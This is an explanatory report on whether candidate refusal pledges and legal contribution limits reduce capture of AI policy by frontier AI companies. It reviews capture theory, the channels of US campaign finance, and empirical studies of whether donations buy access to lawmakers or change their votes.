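# Do Refusal Pledges and Contribution Limits Reduce Industry Capture of AI Policy?

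## What are refusal pledges, contribution limits and policy capture?

Policy capture is the shaping of laws or their enforcement to serve a regulated industry at the public's expense. Campaign money is one way an industry might do this, and American reformers have two standard remedies aimed at that money. A refusal pledge is a candidate's voluntary public promise not to take campaign money from a named industry or type of donor. A contribution limit is a legal cap or ban on what a donor may give to a candidate, party or committee.

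Congress banned corporate contributions to federal candidates in 1907, and the present system of contribution limits dates from the 1970s. Refusal pledges became common much later. At least 52 candidates refused money from corporate political action committees (PACs) in the 2018 elections, according to *No PAC Money Pledges Are in*, a guide from Campaign Legal Center, a non-profit that favours tighter campaign finance rules. In the 2020 cycle every major Democratic presidential candidate did the same.

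Both remedies are now relevant to artificial intelligence. Lawmakers are writing rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The industry has responded partly by spending money on elections. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes a super PAC that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies" and whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

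### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he wrote that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The article has been associated with the term "regulatory capture" ever since, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in it.

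Stigler treated regulation as a market. An industry wants things that only the state can supply: subsidies, barriers against new rivals, curbs on substitute products and fixed prices. The seller is a political party, which needs votes and resources. The resources may be campaign contributions, help with fund-raising or jobs for party workers. Voters rarely block the sale, because each of them loses too little to make it worth finding out what happened. His leading example was the quota on imported oil, which by his figures cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. Refiners preferred the quota because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm.

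*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes a broad and a narrow definition of capture from Ernesto Dal Bó, an economist who reviewed the literature in 2006. The broad definition is the process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". The narrow one is the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. The narrow definition leaves out legislatures, where most campaign money goes. The broad one includes any influence by special interests, even if it leaves the public better off.

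In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define regulation as captured when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs it, "in law or application", away from the public interest and toward the industry's own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore state a view of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn, show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Evidence that a lawmaker took money from the AI industry and then voted against an AI bill does not by itself meet any of these tests.

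People disagree about which AI rules serve the public interest, and so about which outcomes count as capture. Dickinson, a law professor, holds that general law on fraud, injury and contract already covers most harms from new technology, and that special AI statutes mainly protect the largest companies, which can afford to comply. On that view, strict AI law is the product of capture. Birhane and colleagues instead see capture in delay, dilution and non-enforcement. Carpenter and Moss recognize both kinds. Stigler worried about regulation that keeps competitors out, while Carpenter and Moss use "corrosive capture" for the weakening of rules that cost an industry money, and they judge that most recent complaints are of this second kind. One of their examples is preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators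 used it to stop states from applying their mortgage laws to federally chartered lenders.

Dal Bó wrote in 2006 that empirical evidence on the causes and consequences of capture "is scarce", and Moss and Carpenter still found this broadly true in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* (2014). They also think capture is nearly always a matter of degree, so a rule distorted by industry may still do more good than no rule.

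### Lawmakers and agencies

An industry can capture the legislature to get the statutes it wants, or capture the agency that applies them to get lenient rules, licences and inspections. Stigler's own cases, state weight limits on trucks and occupational licensing, were mostly the work of legislatures. Earlier scholars had studied agencies, and often cited an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because with age the commission would come to "take the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter contains a prediction by an interested party and does not show that the commission later behaved that way.

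The distinction matters for pledges and limits because agency officials do not run for office and have no campaigns to fund. A rule about donations can affect them only indirectly, through the politicians who appoint them, write their statutes and set their budgets. Those politicians do have influence. A Stanford paper, *Communication Policy Reform, Interest Groups, and Legislative Capture*, argues that agencies are generally eager to please, or at least appease, the members of Congress who oversee them. But companies can also influence officials without campaign money, for example through the prospect of a job in the industry.

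### The channels of political money

Federal law treats each route for political money differently. The caps below come from *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), a chart from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign finance law.

| Channel | Who may pay in | Federal cap, 2025–26 | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution to a candidate's campaign | Individuals and PACs, but not companies | $3,500 per election from an individual; $5,000 per election from a multicandidate PAC | Names of donors who give more than $200 |
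| Corporate PAC | A company's executives, shareholders and some other staff | $5,000 a year from each person | Donors above $200, and every gift to a candidate |
| Leadership PAC | Individuals and other PACs | $5,000 a year from each | Donors above $200, and gifts to candidates |
| Super PAC | Individuals, companies, unions and other groups | None | Donors above $200, though a donor may be a group that hides its own funders |
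| 501(c)(4) group | Individuals, companies and other groups | None | Spending on election ads, but usually not the donors |
| Lobbying | Any company or group | None | Quarterly reports of sums spent, subjects and lobbyists' names |

The cap on direct contributions applies to each election, and a primary and a general election count separately. An individual could therefore give one candidate $7,000, or $3,500 per election, for the cycle that ran from November 6, 2024 to November 3, 2026, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025). A PAC with "multicandidate" status could give $10,000 over the cycle. That status requires six months' registration, more than 50 donors and contributions to at least five federal candidates. Other PACs had the same $3,500 cap per election as individuals.

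A company may not put its own money into its corporate PAC's donations, though it may pay the committee's running costs. The PAC collects money from people at the company and donates it in capped sums. Those people may also give in their own names, and these donations often add up to more than the PAC's. Twenty executives who each give the maximum supply $140,000, fourteen times what the PAC can. Gathering such cheques is known as bundling. Campaigns must disclose it only when the bundler is a registered lobbyist who passes a threshold, which was $23,300 in 2025 according to Nossaman's *Federal Election Cycle Contribution Limits Increased for 2025-2026* (2025).

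Leadership PACs give the same donor a second way to help the same politician. Members of Congress set them up "to support candidates for various federal and nonfederal offices", according to the FEC's *Leadership PACs*. In practice, this means helping colleagues and earning their goodwill. A corporate PAC that has given a member's campaign its full $10,000 can give the member's leadership PAC another $10,000 over the two years. The member can't freely spend this money on re-election. Under the rules in the FEC's *Nonconnected PAC Operations, Part 2* (2026), if a leadership PAC pays costs that the campaign should have paid, the payment counts as a contribution subject to the cap.

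Super PACs exist because court rulings in 2010 removed the caps on money that groups spend independently of candidates. They may not give to a candidate or coordinate with one, but some have close ties to the candidate they support. Campaign Legal Center describes three super PACs that former aides of Hillary Clinton created and ran for the 2016 race, one of which spent over $130 million on advertising. Other super PACs are completely separate from the candidate, who learns of their spending only when the ads run. Candidates cannot shut down a super PAC, even if they disown it.

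A 501(c)(4) group is a non-profit advocacy organisation, named after a section of the tax code. It may spend on elections if politics is not its main activity, and it usually does not have to name its donors. It may also give to a super PAC, whose public report then lists the group but not its donors.

Lobbying is separate from election spending. Companies pay staff or outside firms to press their case with officials, and they can do this without giving to any campaign. Federal law requires them to report how much they spend, the subjects they lobby on, and which chambers and agencies they contact, but not which lawmakers they meet. Campaign Legal Center notes that many people who take part in lobbying never have to register.

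### A promise and a law

Unlike a contribution limit, which binds every candidate and donor and carries legal penalties, a refusal pledge binds only the candidates who make it, and the penalty for breaking it is embarrassment. In 2018 dozens of congressional candidates pledged to refuse fossil fuel money. Some later came off the list of signers after news that their campaigns had accepted large contributions from oil and gas executives.

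The effect of a refusal pledge depends on its wording. A candidate who refuses corporate PAC money can still accept donations from a trade association's PAC, which may draw on similar sources, and from executives personally. Refusing all PAC money excludes trade association PACs, but also unions and issue groups such as EMILY's List. The fossil fuel pledge covers one industry's PACs, lobbyists and executives, so somebody has to decide who counts as an executive and which companies belong to the industry.

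Pledges do have advantages over the law. A candidate can adopt one immediately without an act of Congress, set the amount at zero, and single out an industry, whereas the $3,500 cap is the same for an oil executive and a schoolteacher. But a candidate who pledges gives up money that an opponent who makes no pledge can still take. Neither pledges nor contribution limits affect outside spending, the election spending of groups independent of the candidate, which the candidate cannot accept or refuse.

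### Four conditions for an effect on capture

For a pledge or a limit to reduce capture by cutting off money, four things must all be true.

1. **The money changes what lawmakers do.** Donors may simply give to politicians who already agree with them, a pattern that researchers call selection. If so, a lawmaker who refuses the money goes on acting as before.
2. **The rule covers that money.** A ban on corporate PAC cheques does nothing about influence that comes from executives' personal gifts or from a super PAC.
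3. **The money does not move to another channel.** Economists call such a move substitution. A company that cannot give to a candidate may give to the party, to a 501(c)(4) group or to its lobbyists.
4. **The changed conduct alters policy.** One member of the House who becomes more independent is one vote in 435, and the bill may die in a committee on which that member does not sit.

The conditions' effects multiply together, so modest losses at each stage leave little at the end. If, for illustration, donations account for a fifth of an industry's influence over a bill, a pledge covers half of those donations, and half of the blocked money is redirected to other channels of influence, the pledge removes 5 per cent of the industry's influence (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). The fourth condition still has to be met. But if one channel carries most of the influence and has no good substitute, closing it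 matters a lot.

Two effects do not fit this scheme well. The first is fear of retaliation. Stigler wrote that if a representative denied ten large industries their favours, they would devote themselves to electing "a more complaisant successor", and Carpenter and Moss cite later models in which officials give way to a threat that nobody has to carry out. A lawmaker who has never taken money from AI companies may still vote differently because of what a super PAC could spend against her, and unspent money does not appear in the records. The second effect is reputational and favours pledges. Campaign Legal Center calls the refusal of corporate PAC money a "symbolic expression" of commitment to reform. Even if the sums refused are trivial, a pledge can have consequences if voters remember it and punish a candidate who later does the industry a favour.

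### Why oil, gas and drug companies are the usual comparison

Birhane and colleagues found that scholars had studied capture by the tobacco, oil, pharmaceutical and information technology industries but had done little systematic work on AI. Their own study identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, and the evasion or contentious interpretation of existing laws. The count depends on what journalists chose to cover, and the study did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Evidence on refused donations has to come from industries that have faced pledges for longer.

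Oil, gas and pharmaceuticals resemble frontier AI in ways that should, in theory, matter for policy capture. A few large firms have the most to gain. Stigler offered only a "plausible" conjecture that concentrated industries can invest more in a campaign for legislation, because fewer firms can leave others to pay. The stakes are also high, since a change in drilling rules or drug approval can decide whether a product is worth making, and the same may be true of rules on releasing AI models.

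Because the rules are also technical, officials depend on the industry for information. Drug regulation tightened after thalidomide, a medicine that caused birth defects and deaths in the 1960s, and companies now have to prove that a new drug is safe and effective. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman points out that large established firms can bear the cost of such proof far better than small innovators can. Dickinson sees the same danger in AI, where the technology changes fast and the companies know much more than the government. His example is California's 2018 privacy law, which legislators hurried through to head off a ballot initiative, relying in part, by his account, on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. Refusal pledges would not prevent this kind of influence.

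The comparison has limits. Many people in an oil-producing district work in the industry or earn royalties from it, so their representative has reason to side with oil companies whether or not they donate. A study that finds a correlation between donations and votes has to separate the effect of donations from that of constituents' interests. Frontier AI developers have fewer such districts, so their donations may matter more than an oil company's, or lawmakers may feel freer to ignore them. The theory is consistent with either outcome.

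## Do campaign contributions buy access to lawmakers?

Congressional offices probably give donors more time with senior people than they give other constituents, although the best evidence is a single experiment with few meetings. Access means time and attention from a lawmaker or senior staff, which is much less than a changed vote. But a lawmaker who hears mainly from donors may act differently even without striking a bargain, so access is one way money could meet the first condition for capture, that it changes what lawmakers do.

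Donors choose whom to support, which makes it hard to tell whether contributions buy access. Lawmakers may like talking to people who share their views, and if donors give to such lawmakers, they will get more meetings even if no office checks who gave. Comparing an office's own donors with people who have donated elsewhere can instead understate the effect of giving, because the office may treat both groups equally well in the hope of a first gift from the second. A clean test needs identical requests, with only the office's knowledge of the donations varied.

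### A randomised request for a meeting

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment that two political scientists built into a lobbying campaign in the summer of 2013. CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group with about 3.5 million members, was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. It asked for meetings with all 191 House members of one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill. In each district, it first found about a dozen of its own members who had donated to political campaigns and were willing to attend.

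The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three with similar voting records, ideology, seniority and districts. In each group, one office chosen at random got an email offering a meeting with "local campaign donors". The other two got the same email with "local constituents" instead. One office dropped out because of a misdirected email, leaving 64 that received the donor version and 127 that received the constituent version.

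The email asked for 30 minutes with the member or, failing that, an aide. CREDO sent only one reminder. All the guests were donors in both conditions, so nobody deceived the offices about who was coming. Neither version of the email named the guests or mentioned any gift to the lawmaker.

Before looking at the results, the researchers ranked the people an office might send, with the member first, then the chief of staff, who is the most senior aide, and then the legislative director or deputy chief of staff. Each row of the table gives the share of offices that sent someone of at least that rank.

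| Most senior person who attended | Offices told "constituents" (127) | Offices told "donors" (64) | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.07 |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.006 |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.005 |
| Legislative assistant, district director or above | 30.7% | 37.5% | 0.17 |
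| Anyone from the office | 43.3% | 48.4% | 0.26 |

The word "donors" made a meeting with the member or chief of staff about five times as likely. It made no clear difference to whether the office granted a meeting at all. (The article's text gives 56.7 and 51.6 per cent as the shares of offices that scheduled any meeting, but its table lists those figures as the shares that scheduled none. TIME reported 86 meetings in total, which matches the table.)

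These percentages rest on few cases. Eight of the 64 offices in the donor group sent the member or chief of staff, compared with three of the 127 in the constituent group. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, so the effect is probably real, but the true ratio between the two rates could easily be closer to two or to ten.

### Why the offices preferred donors

Random assignment shows that the wording caused the difference, but not why. Kalla and Broockman list several possibilities. An office may have hoped that the guests would give to the member, or feared that they would give to an opponent. Staff may have assumed that donors know more about policy, care more about the issue, or are a better guide to what party activists think. The mention of donations could have suggested that CREDO itself took the bill seriously. In their summary for the journal's website, *How Campaign Money Facilitates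 Access to Policymakers*, they add that offices may have read the mention of donations as an implicit threat.

Why staff favoured donors matters for refusal pledges. If staff wanted contributions, a member who refuses the guests' money has less reason to meet them. If staff thought donors were better informed, a pledge changes nothing, because the guests still donate. The email never mentioned gifts to the member, so the offices were responding to a general habit of giving. A lawmaker who refuses an industry's contributions may still care whether its executives give to her party or to her opponent.

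The experiment also involved only one group, one bill and one party. Kalla and Broockman expect the effect to be at least as large for rich donors who hand over their cheques in person, since changing a few words in an email is a weak treatment. That's plausible, but a company's lobbyist is more likely to get a meeting without contributing than a dozen people on a liberal mailing list are. If the lobbyist would get the meeting anyway, the contribution adds less.

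The extra access did not visibly help the bill. Nine members cosponsored it during the study, in equal proportions across the two conditions, and the House never voted on it. The comparison could not have detected a modest effect with so few cosponsors.

### Experiments that found no donor advantage

The largest experiment to find no evidence that donors get more access took place in city government. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez (2020), in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, emailed a council member in each of 1,392 municipalities in California, Texas, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania, asking for a copy of every email the member had received in the past week. Each sender claimed to be either a frequent voter or a frequent political donor, chosen at random. A random half of the emails also cited the state's freedom of information law and mentioned a lawyer.

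Donors were about one percentage point less likely than voters to get a reply and one point less likely to get the documents, and both gaps were well within the range of chance. The sample was large enough that the margin of error allows for a donor advantage in replies of about four points at most. Citing the law raised the reply rate by 9 points and the rate of full compliance by 5.

Jenkins and colleagues treat a records request as the lowest level of access, which has to come before any longer conversation. But a request differs from a meeting in ways that could hide a donor effect. The law requires a city to answer everyone, while a member of Congress can turn down any meeting. Staff or lawyers wrote about two thirds of the replies, and forwarding documents takes little of a politician's time. The request was also mildly hostile because it sought the council member's own inbox, which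 makes it a nuisance even when it comes from a donor. *Electoral Incentives and Government Transparency* (Fisman, Malatinszky and Yegen, 2026) found that state and municipal agencies in high-corruption settings reject and delay more records requests before elections, which suggests that officials sometimes think about what the documents might reveal.

In a survey for *More than Mere Access*, Furnas, LaPira and colleagues (2023) described a person with a request to 436 congressional staffers, varying who the person was, what they wanted and what evidence they offered. Staffers were no more willing to meet donors or lobbyists than to meet constituents. An older experiment by Chin, Bond and Geva (2000), described by Jenkins and colleagues, also found that congressional staff gave no preference to requests on behalf of a PAC.

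One reason to give the field experiment more weight is that staffers answering a survey know which answer sounds proper, while the CREDO offices thought they were handling an ordinary request. But the results may not conflict much. Furnas and colleagues asked whether staff would take a meeting, and the CREDO offices were also about as ready to meet constituents as donors. The offices tended to send more senior people to meet donors, so an ordinary constituent can usually hope to meet a junior aide, and being a donor improves the chance of meeting the lawmaker.

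### Who asks, and who gets in

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires lobbyists for foreign clients to disclose which officials they contact and which campaigns they give to. These filings can help show who gets meetings, which ordinary lobbying reports can't establish. Liu (2022), in *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, used machine learning to identify requests for access in thousands of these filings from 1998 to 2019 and to classify each request as successful or not.

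The lobbyists in Liu's study sought access almost exclusively to lawmakers they had already given money to. Among those who asked, contributors succeeded more often than non-contributors, and their advantage was greater in reaching the lawmaker in person than in reaching staff. However, contributions were associated with more success only when the lawmaker was in the same party as the lobbyist and ideologically close. Liu does not claim that the money caused the access, and the same pattern would appear if lobbyists gave to friends and then visited them.

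The CREDO experiment has a similar limit, because its emails offered to explain what the lawmaker's own "base" wanted. Neither study shows that contributions buy access to lawmakers who are unsympathetic to the donor.

### Donors follow power

Another approach is to look at what donors do when a lawmaker's power changes but her opinions don't. When a party loses many seats in Congress, it also loses committee seats, and some of its members are forced off their committees, which political scientists call committee exile. Powell and Grimmer (2016), in *Money in Exile*, found that the industries a committee oversees cut their contributions to exiled members and gave instead to the committee's new members from the other party. Partisan donors gave the exiles more, presumably because losing a committee seat doesn't change a member's partisanship.

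Powell and Grimmer conclude that business donors want short-term access to whoever has influence at the time. Businesses that gave mainly to support people who agreed with them would have had little reason to drop the exiles.

State legislatures offer many more changes in committee membership to study. Fouirnaies and Hall (2016), in *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?*, matched committee memberships in all 99 state legislative chambers from 1988 to 2014 to campaign donations. They compared the change in an industry's contributions to legislators who joined the committee that oversees it with the change over the same period for legislators who did not. Joining raised the industry's contributions by roughly 25 per cent. Donors from unrelated industries mostly did not respond.

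The raw gap in contributions between committee members and other legislators is several times larger than the increase that follows joining a committee. Industries were already giving more to future members before they joined, so the raw gap reflects both selection and the pursuit of power. The increase after joining was largest in insurance, followed by agriculture and banking, and was close to zero in education and defence. Fouirnaies and Hall argue that industries are most attentive where state policy affects them most.

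Donors also valued control over procedure. Legislators who joined a Rules committee, which sets the terms for debating bills, raised much more money, while joining the committees on spending and taxation brought little. The power to assign members to committees increased a legislator's contributions more than the average seat on a relevant policy committee did. To separate this power from the other attractions of leadership, Fouirnaies and Hall used reforms that moved it from one office to another. Where states had introduced term limits, interest groups stopped courting the people who make committee assignments but kept giving to committee members, which makes sense if influence over assignments takes years to benefit donors.

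Companies keep seeking access even when giving is awkward. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, many firms cut their contributions to politicians whose conduct they objected to. But they still gave relatively more to party leaders and members of influential committees, according to PoliSciData's summary of *Principled Pragmatism*, a 2025 article by Meli and Gawehns.

Donations to retiring lawmakers are even more telling, because the money can't help re-elect them. These members may not raise money for a campaign, but they may still solicit it for their leadership PACs and take any leftover money with them when they leave. Political Wire's *Departing Lawmakers Lean on Lobbyists for Cash* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that lobbyists and corporations sometimes balk at these requests or pay grudgingly, partly because the member may soon be a rival lobbyist. The attraction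 is "valuable time with someone still in office".

This evidence shows what donors believe they are getting, and donors can be wrong. Roughly 95 per cent of publicly traded US firms have never contributed to a campaign, according to the published version of *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?*. That counts against access being very valuable, since more firms would presumably pay if a few thousand dollars reliably bought a hearing worth millions. Perhaps most of them have little at stake in any particular committee, or get their hearing through lobbyists. The firms that do give choose recipients carefully, which would be odd if access were worthless.

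### From a meeting to a law

Access matters partly because lawmakers have little time, and meeting one group leaves less of it for others. In the late 1970s, a House commission cited by Liu found that the average representative spent 1.1 per cent of the working week with interest groups, or about 40 minutes of a 60-hour week. *Access scarcity, legislative generalization, and the business-oriented shift of the congressional agenda*, a 2024 article in *Business and Politics*, cites research showing that most members take on more subjects than they can properly master. Fundraising takes up more of their time. One House Democrat, quoted by NOTUS and relayed by Political Wire (2026), complained of having to choose between committee work and meetings with individual donors.

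Groups that get meetings also bring information, most of which favours their side. A company can truthfully tell a lawmaker what a rule would cost while leaving out the harm it would prevent. If nobody on the other side gets a comparable meeting, the lawmaker may be honestly persuaded without any bribe.

Congressional staff seem open to influence from business groups. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed 101 chiefs of staff, legislative directors and similar aides in August 2016. Four in five said that constituents' opinions were extremely or very important to the advice they gave. Yet they misjudged those opinions on all five issues in the survey, including gun control and the minimum wage, and often thought their constituents were more conservative than they were. Aides who had more contact with corporate and conservative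 groups made larger errors. In an experiment within the survey, aides judged letters from businesses to be more representative of their constituents than letters from ordinary constituents.

The same survey contains the most direct evidence that contributions and opinions are linked. It used a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. Only some of the lists include the embarrassing statement, and the difference in average count between lists with and without it gives the share of people to whom it applies. By this method, about 45 per cent of the aides had changed their opinion about legislation after a group gave their member a contribution.

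That number is striking, but fewer than one in ten of the aides who received the survey answered it, and an estimate from 101 people has a wide margin of error. The estimate also doesn't show whether the gift itself changed their minds or led to a meeting at which the group made a good case.

Much of what an industry wants is settled long before the whole chamber votes. Staff draft the bill, a committee amends it, and in the House the Rules Committee decides whether members can propose changes on the floor. Someone who reaches a legislative director while a definition or exemption is still undecided can change the law in ways that don't show up in any roll-call vote. Industries seem to understand this, since they donate to members of the relevant committees and to people with procedural power.

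The main rival explanation is that lobbyists mostly help people who already agree with them. Jenkins and colleagues trace this idea to the political scientists Hall and Deardorff, who described lobbying as a subsidy in which lobbyists provide research and other help that lets sympathetic lawmakers get more done. Liu's finding about like-minded lawmakers fits this idea well. So does another finding from Furnas and colleagues, that staffers were more likely to use information, and to recommend action on it, when it came from a think tank that shared their ideology.

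If that is right, contributions can change policy even though they change few minds. A lawmaker who would support an industry on 20 issues has time to work on perhaps three, and the company that gets a meeting can influence which three she picks. Studies of roll-call votes would find no effect, because she would have voted the same way on all 20 without the money.

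## Do campaign contributions change how lawmakers vote?

Campaign contributions probably have little effect on most recorded votes. Lawmakers vote mainly with their party, their constituents and their own opinions, and when researchers follow the same lawmakers over several years, the apparent effect of money usually shrinks or vanishes. The main exceptions are votes on a benefit for a single industry. There is also fair evidence that money influences what committees do before any vote.

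### How selection misleads

Lawmakers who receive an industry's money tend to vote its way more often than lawmakers who don't. But donors tend to give to people who already agree with them, which could produce that pattern by itself.

In a hypothetical chamber of ten lawmakers voting on a tax break for shipbuilders, six come from port towns and have always favoured it, and the other four oppose it. The shipbuilders' PAC gives $5,000 to each supporter and nothing to the opponents. The tax break passes 6–4, with every recipient voting yes. Contributions correlate perfectly with votes, yet the result would have been the same without the money. If the six had instead been undecided until the cheques arrived, the public records would look the same.

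Selection can also hide influence. Suppose that five of the ten lawmakers are safe supporters of the tax break, one is a safe opponent and four lean against it. The PAC gives only to the four, and two of them switch. The tax break now passes 7–3 instead of failing on a 5–5 tie. But only half of the recipients voted yes, compared with five of the six lawmakers who got nothing, so a simple comparison would wrongly suggest that the money reduced support.

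Real donors do both, and some send money after a vote as thanks. To measure influence, researchers need to know how each recipient would have voted without the money, which no record contains. The better studies differ mainly in how they try to estimate that vote.

### Forty papers and a puzzle

Most early research looked at roll-call votes, in which the chamber records each lawmaker's choice. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) surveyed nearly 40 articles on PAC contributions and votes in Congress. In about three out of four tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor.

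They also analyzed the scores that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave House members from 1978 to 1994 for their votes on bills it cared about. With the usual statistical controls, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with an increase of at most two points on the 100-point scale, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican was associated with an increase of more than 30. The estimated effect of contributions disappeared when they compared each member only with the same member in other years, a method called member fixed effects that controls for anything constant about a person.

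This result helps with a puzzle that the economist Gordon Tullock posed in 1972. If contributions buy policy, why do companies give so little? Defence contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million in the 2000 elections, and the government bought about $134 billion of equipment and services from the industry that year. Ansolabehere and colleagues quote an estimate that $192,000 from sugar producers in 1985 saved a programme worth more than $5 billion to them over five years. Returns that high should attract more contributions until they fall to ordinary levels. Yet the average PAC gift was $1,700, only 4 per cent of PAC gifts came near the legal maximum, and 40 per cent of the Fortune 500 had no PAC.

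Their answer is that most campaign money comes from individuals, who give for much the same reasons that they give to charity. Politicians can always raise more from these people, so no interest group has much leverage, and companies may get little in return for the little they give. This explanation predates super PACs, and it fits small direct contributions better than it fits a group that can spend $10 million against one candidate.

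Two 2005 reviews, by Thomas Stratmann and by Roscoe and Jenkins, disputed the verdict on votes. *Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Grier, Grier and Mkrtchian, 2022) reports that both found evidence of a relationship between money and votes. The 2003 survey's figures partly support their view. If contributions had no effect and the tests were sound, about 2.5 per cent of tests would show a significant result in the expected direction by chance. The survey's list adds up to 124 such results in 472 tests, or about 26 per cent. Some of the excess must come from selection, since most of the papers did little to correct for it. But a count of insignificant results is poor evidence that contributions have no effect, especially when many of the tests were too weak to detect a modest one.

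### Lawmakers who no longer need the money

Because retiring lawmakers have little use for campaign contributions, Bronars and Lott studied their votes in *Do Campaign Donations Alter How a Politician Votes?* (1997) to test whether donations change votes or simply go to lawmakers who already agree with the donors. Members who had been voting against their own views to please donors should return to those views in their last term, while members whom donors had supported for their views should keep voting as before.

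The study covered 661 House members who served at least two terms between 1977 and 1990, of whom 91 retired. Retiring members who had been receiving corporate PAC money got an average of $34,700 in their next-to-last term and $5,600 in their last, in 1982 dollars. Union money fell by a similar proportion.

Retiring lawmakers who lost more than half of their union money barely changed how they voted. Their scores on the 100-point scale kept by the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, moved 0.14 points towards the unions. Lawmakers who lost money from a national security PAC became about 4 points less friendly to it, as the vote-buying theory predicts, but a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

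The study has less statistical power than the sharp fall in money suggests. The margin of error around the 0.14 figure allows for a shift of about five points either way. Members announced their retirement on average about a year before the election, so many of their last-term votes came before the announcement. Bronars and Lott adjusted for the announcement dates and still found no consistent sign of vote buying. They also recognised that a retiring member may be hoping for a job from the same industry.

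The larger problem is that they measured votes with broad scores, some of which covered hundreds of bills. Such scores would not reveal a member who did one favour a year for one company. In a 2002 study of two votes on banking law, Stratmann also compared members with themselves over time and found that contributions mattered in all six tests.

### One industry, two votes

The sugar study by Grier and colleagues is the clearest test of whether a single industry's money changes votes. The United States supports the price of sugar through loans, production limits and import barriers, which cost consumers an estimated $3 billion to $3.5 billion a year. In June 2013 the House voted 221 to 206 against an amendment to scale back the programme. In May 2018 it voted 278 to 137 against a similar amendment. Between the two votes, the sugar industry increased its contributions to sitting House members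 by more than 50 per cent after inflation.

Grier and colleagues compared each district with itself across two votes. This excluded districts that voted the same way both times, leaving 93 whose vote changed. In this group, a representative who received no sugar money had an estimated 75 per cent chance of voting for reform, compared with about 20 per cent for one who received $15,500. The effect remained when they looked only at the 53 members who were in office for both votes and changed sides, and when they counted only money that arrived before the vote.

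The industry gave about two thirds more to the 47 members who abandoned reform. Its contributions roughly quadrupled in 32 districts where a reform supporter had left and the successor voted with the industry. In 29 of those districts, the successor came from the same party. This strategy was sensible because a newcomer usually needs money more and has no earlier vote to justify.

This is good but not conclusive evidence that contributions moved votes. Comparing a member's votes over time controls for his fixed sympathies, but not for changes in them. If a member became more sympathetic to the sugar programme in 2016 for some unrelated reason, the industry's lobbyists would probably have known and might have given him more. Grier and colleagues controlled for changes in the district's age, education, income and poverty and for seats on the agriculture committee, but no dataset records what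 the lobbyists knew. The estimate also describes only districts whose votes changed, which most did not, however much the industry gave.

Sugar also offers a partial answer to Tullock, because a favourable vote can stay cheap when few donors bid against it. High returns should attract rival donors, but the sugar industry has hardly any. The three largest American candy companies gave House members a total of $152,900 in 2018, against $5.2 million from sugar interests. Consumers have little reason to organise against the programme, since it costs each of them only about $10 a year.

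Grier and colleagues think this explains why the literature disagrees. Studies of general business scores find little once they control for the member or district, while studies of one industry's concrete interest tend to find an effect. The papers listed in the 2003 survey fit this idea. About 15 per cent of the tests in papers covering a variety of issues showed a significant effect in the expected direction, compared with about 42 per cent in papers on a single subject, such as trucking, farm support or banking. However, selection should also be strongest in single-industry studies, because dairy and oil districts elect people who have their own reasons to help those industries.

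### Bills that pass by a handful of votes

Another approach studies the results of votes instead of individual lawmakers. *Vote Buying in the US Congress* (Matter, Roberti and Slotwinski, 2019) assumes that a group buying votes acts rationally. Such a group has no reason to pay if its bill will pass easily, and cannot afford to pay if the bill is hopeless. If the bill is a few votes short, the group should pay the members closest to changing their minds and stop when it has a majority. Over many votes, this would produce fewer results just below 50 per cent and more just above it.

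In a study of 12,404 House roll calls from 1990 to 2014, votes that narrowly passed were about 1.8 times as common as votes that narrowly failed. The ratio was about three in election years, when members need money most. In other years, the difference could have been due to chance.

Matter and colleagues then totaled the contributions that House members received on each day in the four weeks before and after each vote. The daily total was about $190,000 higher around bills that barely passed than around bills that barely failed. The gap opened before the vote, so donors were not simply rewarding a result they liked. Small gifts from individuals, which are unlikely to be attempts to buy influence, showed no such gap. ZEW, the German research institute where Slotwinski works, reports in its summary *Interest Groups in the US Influence Voting Behaviour on Contested Bills* that giving was heaviest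 from about ten days before a vote to the day after.

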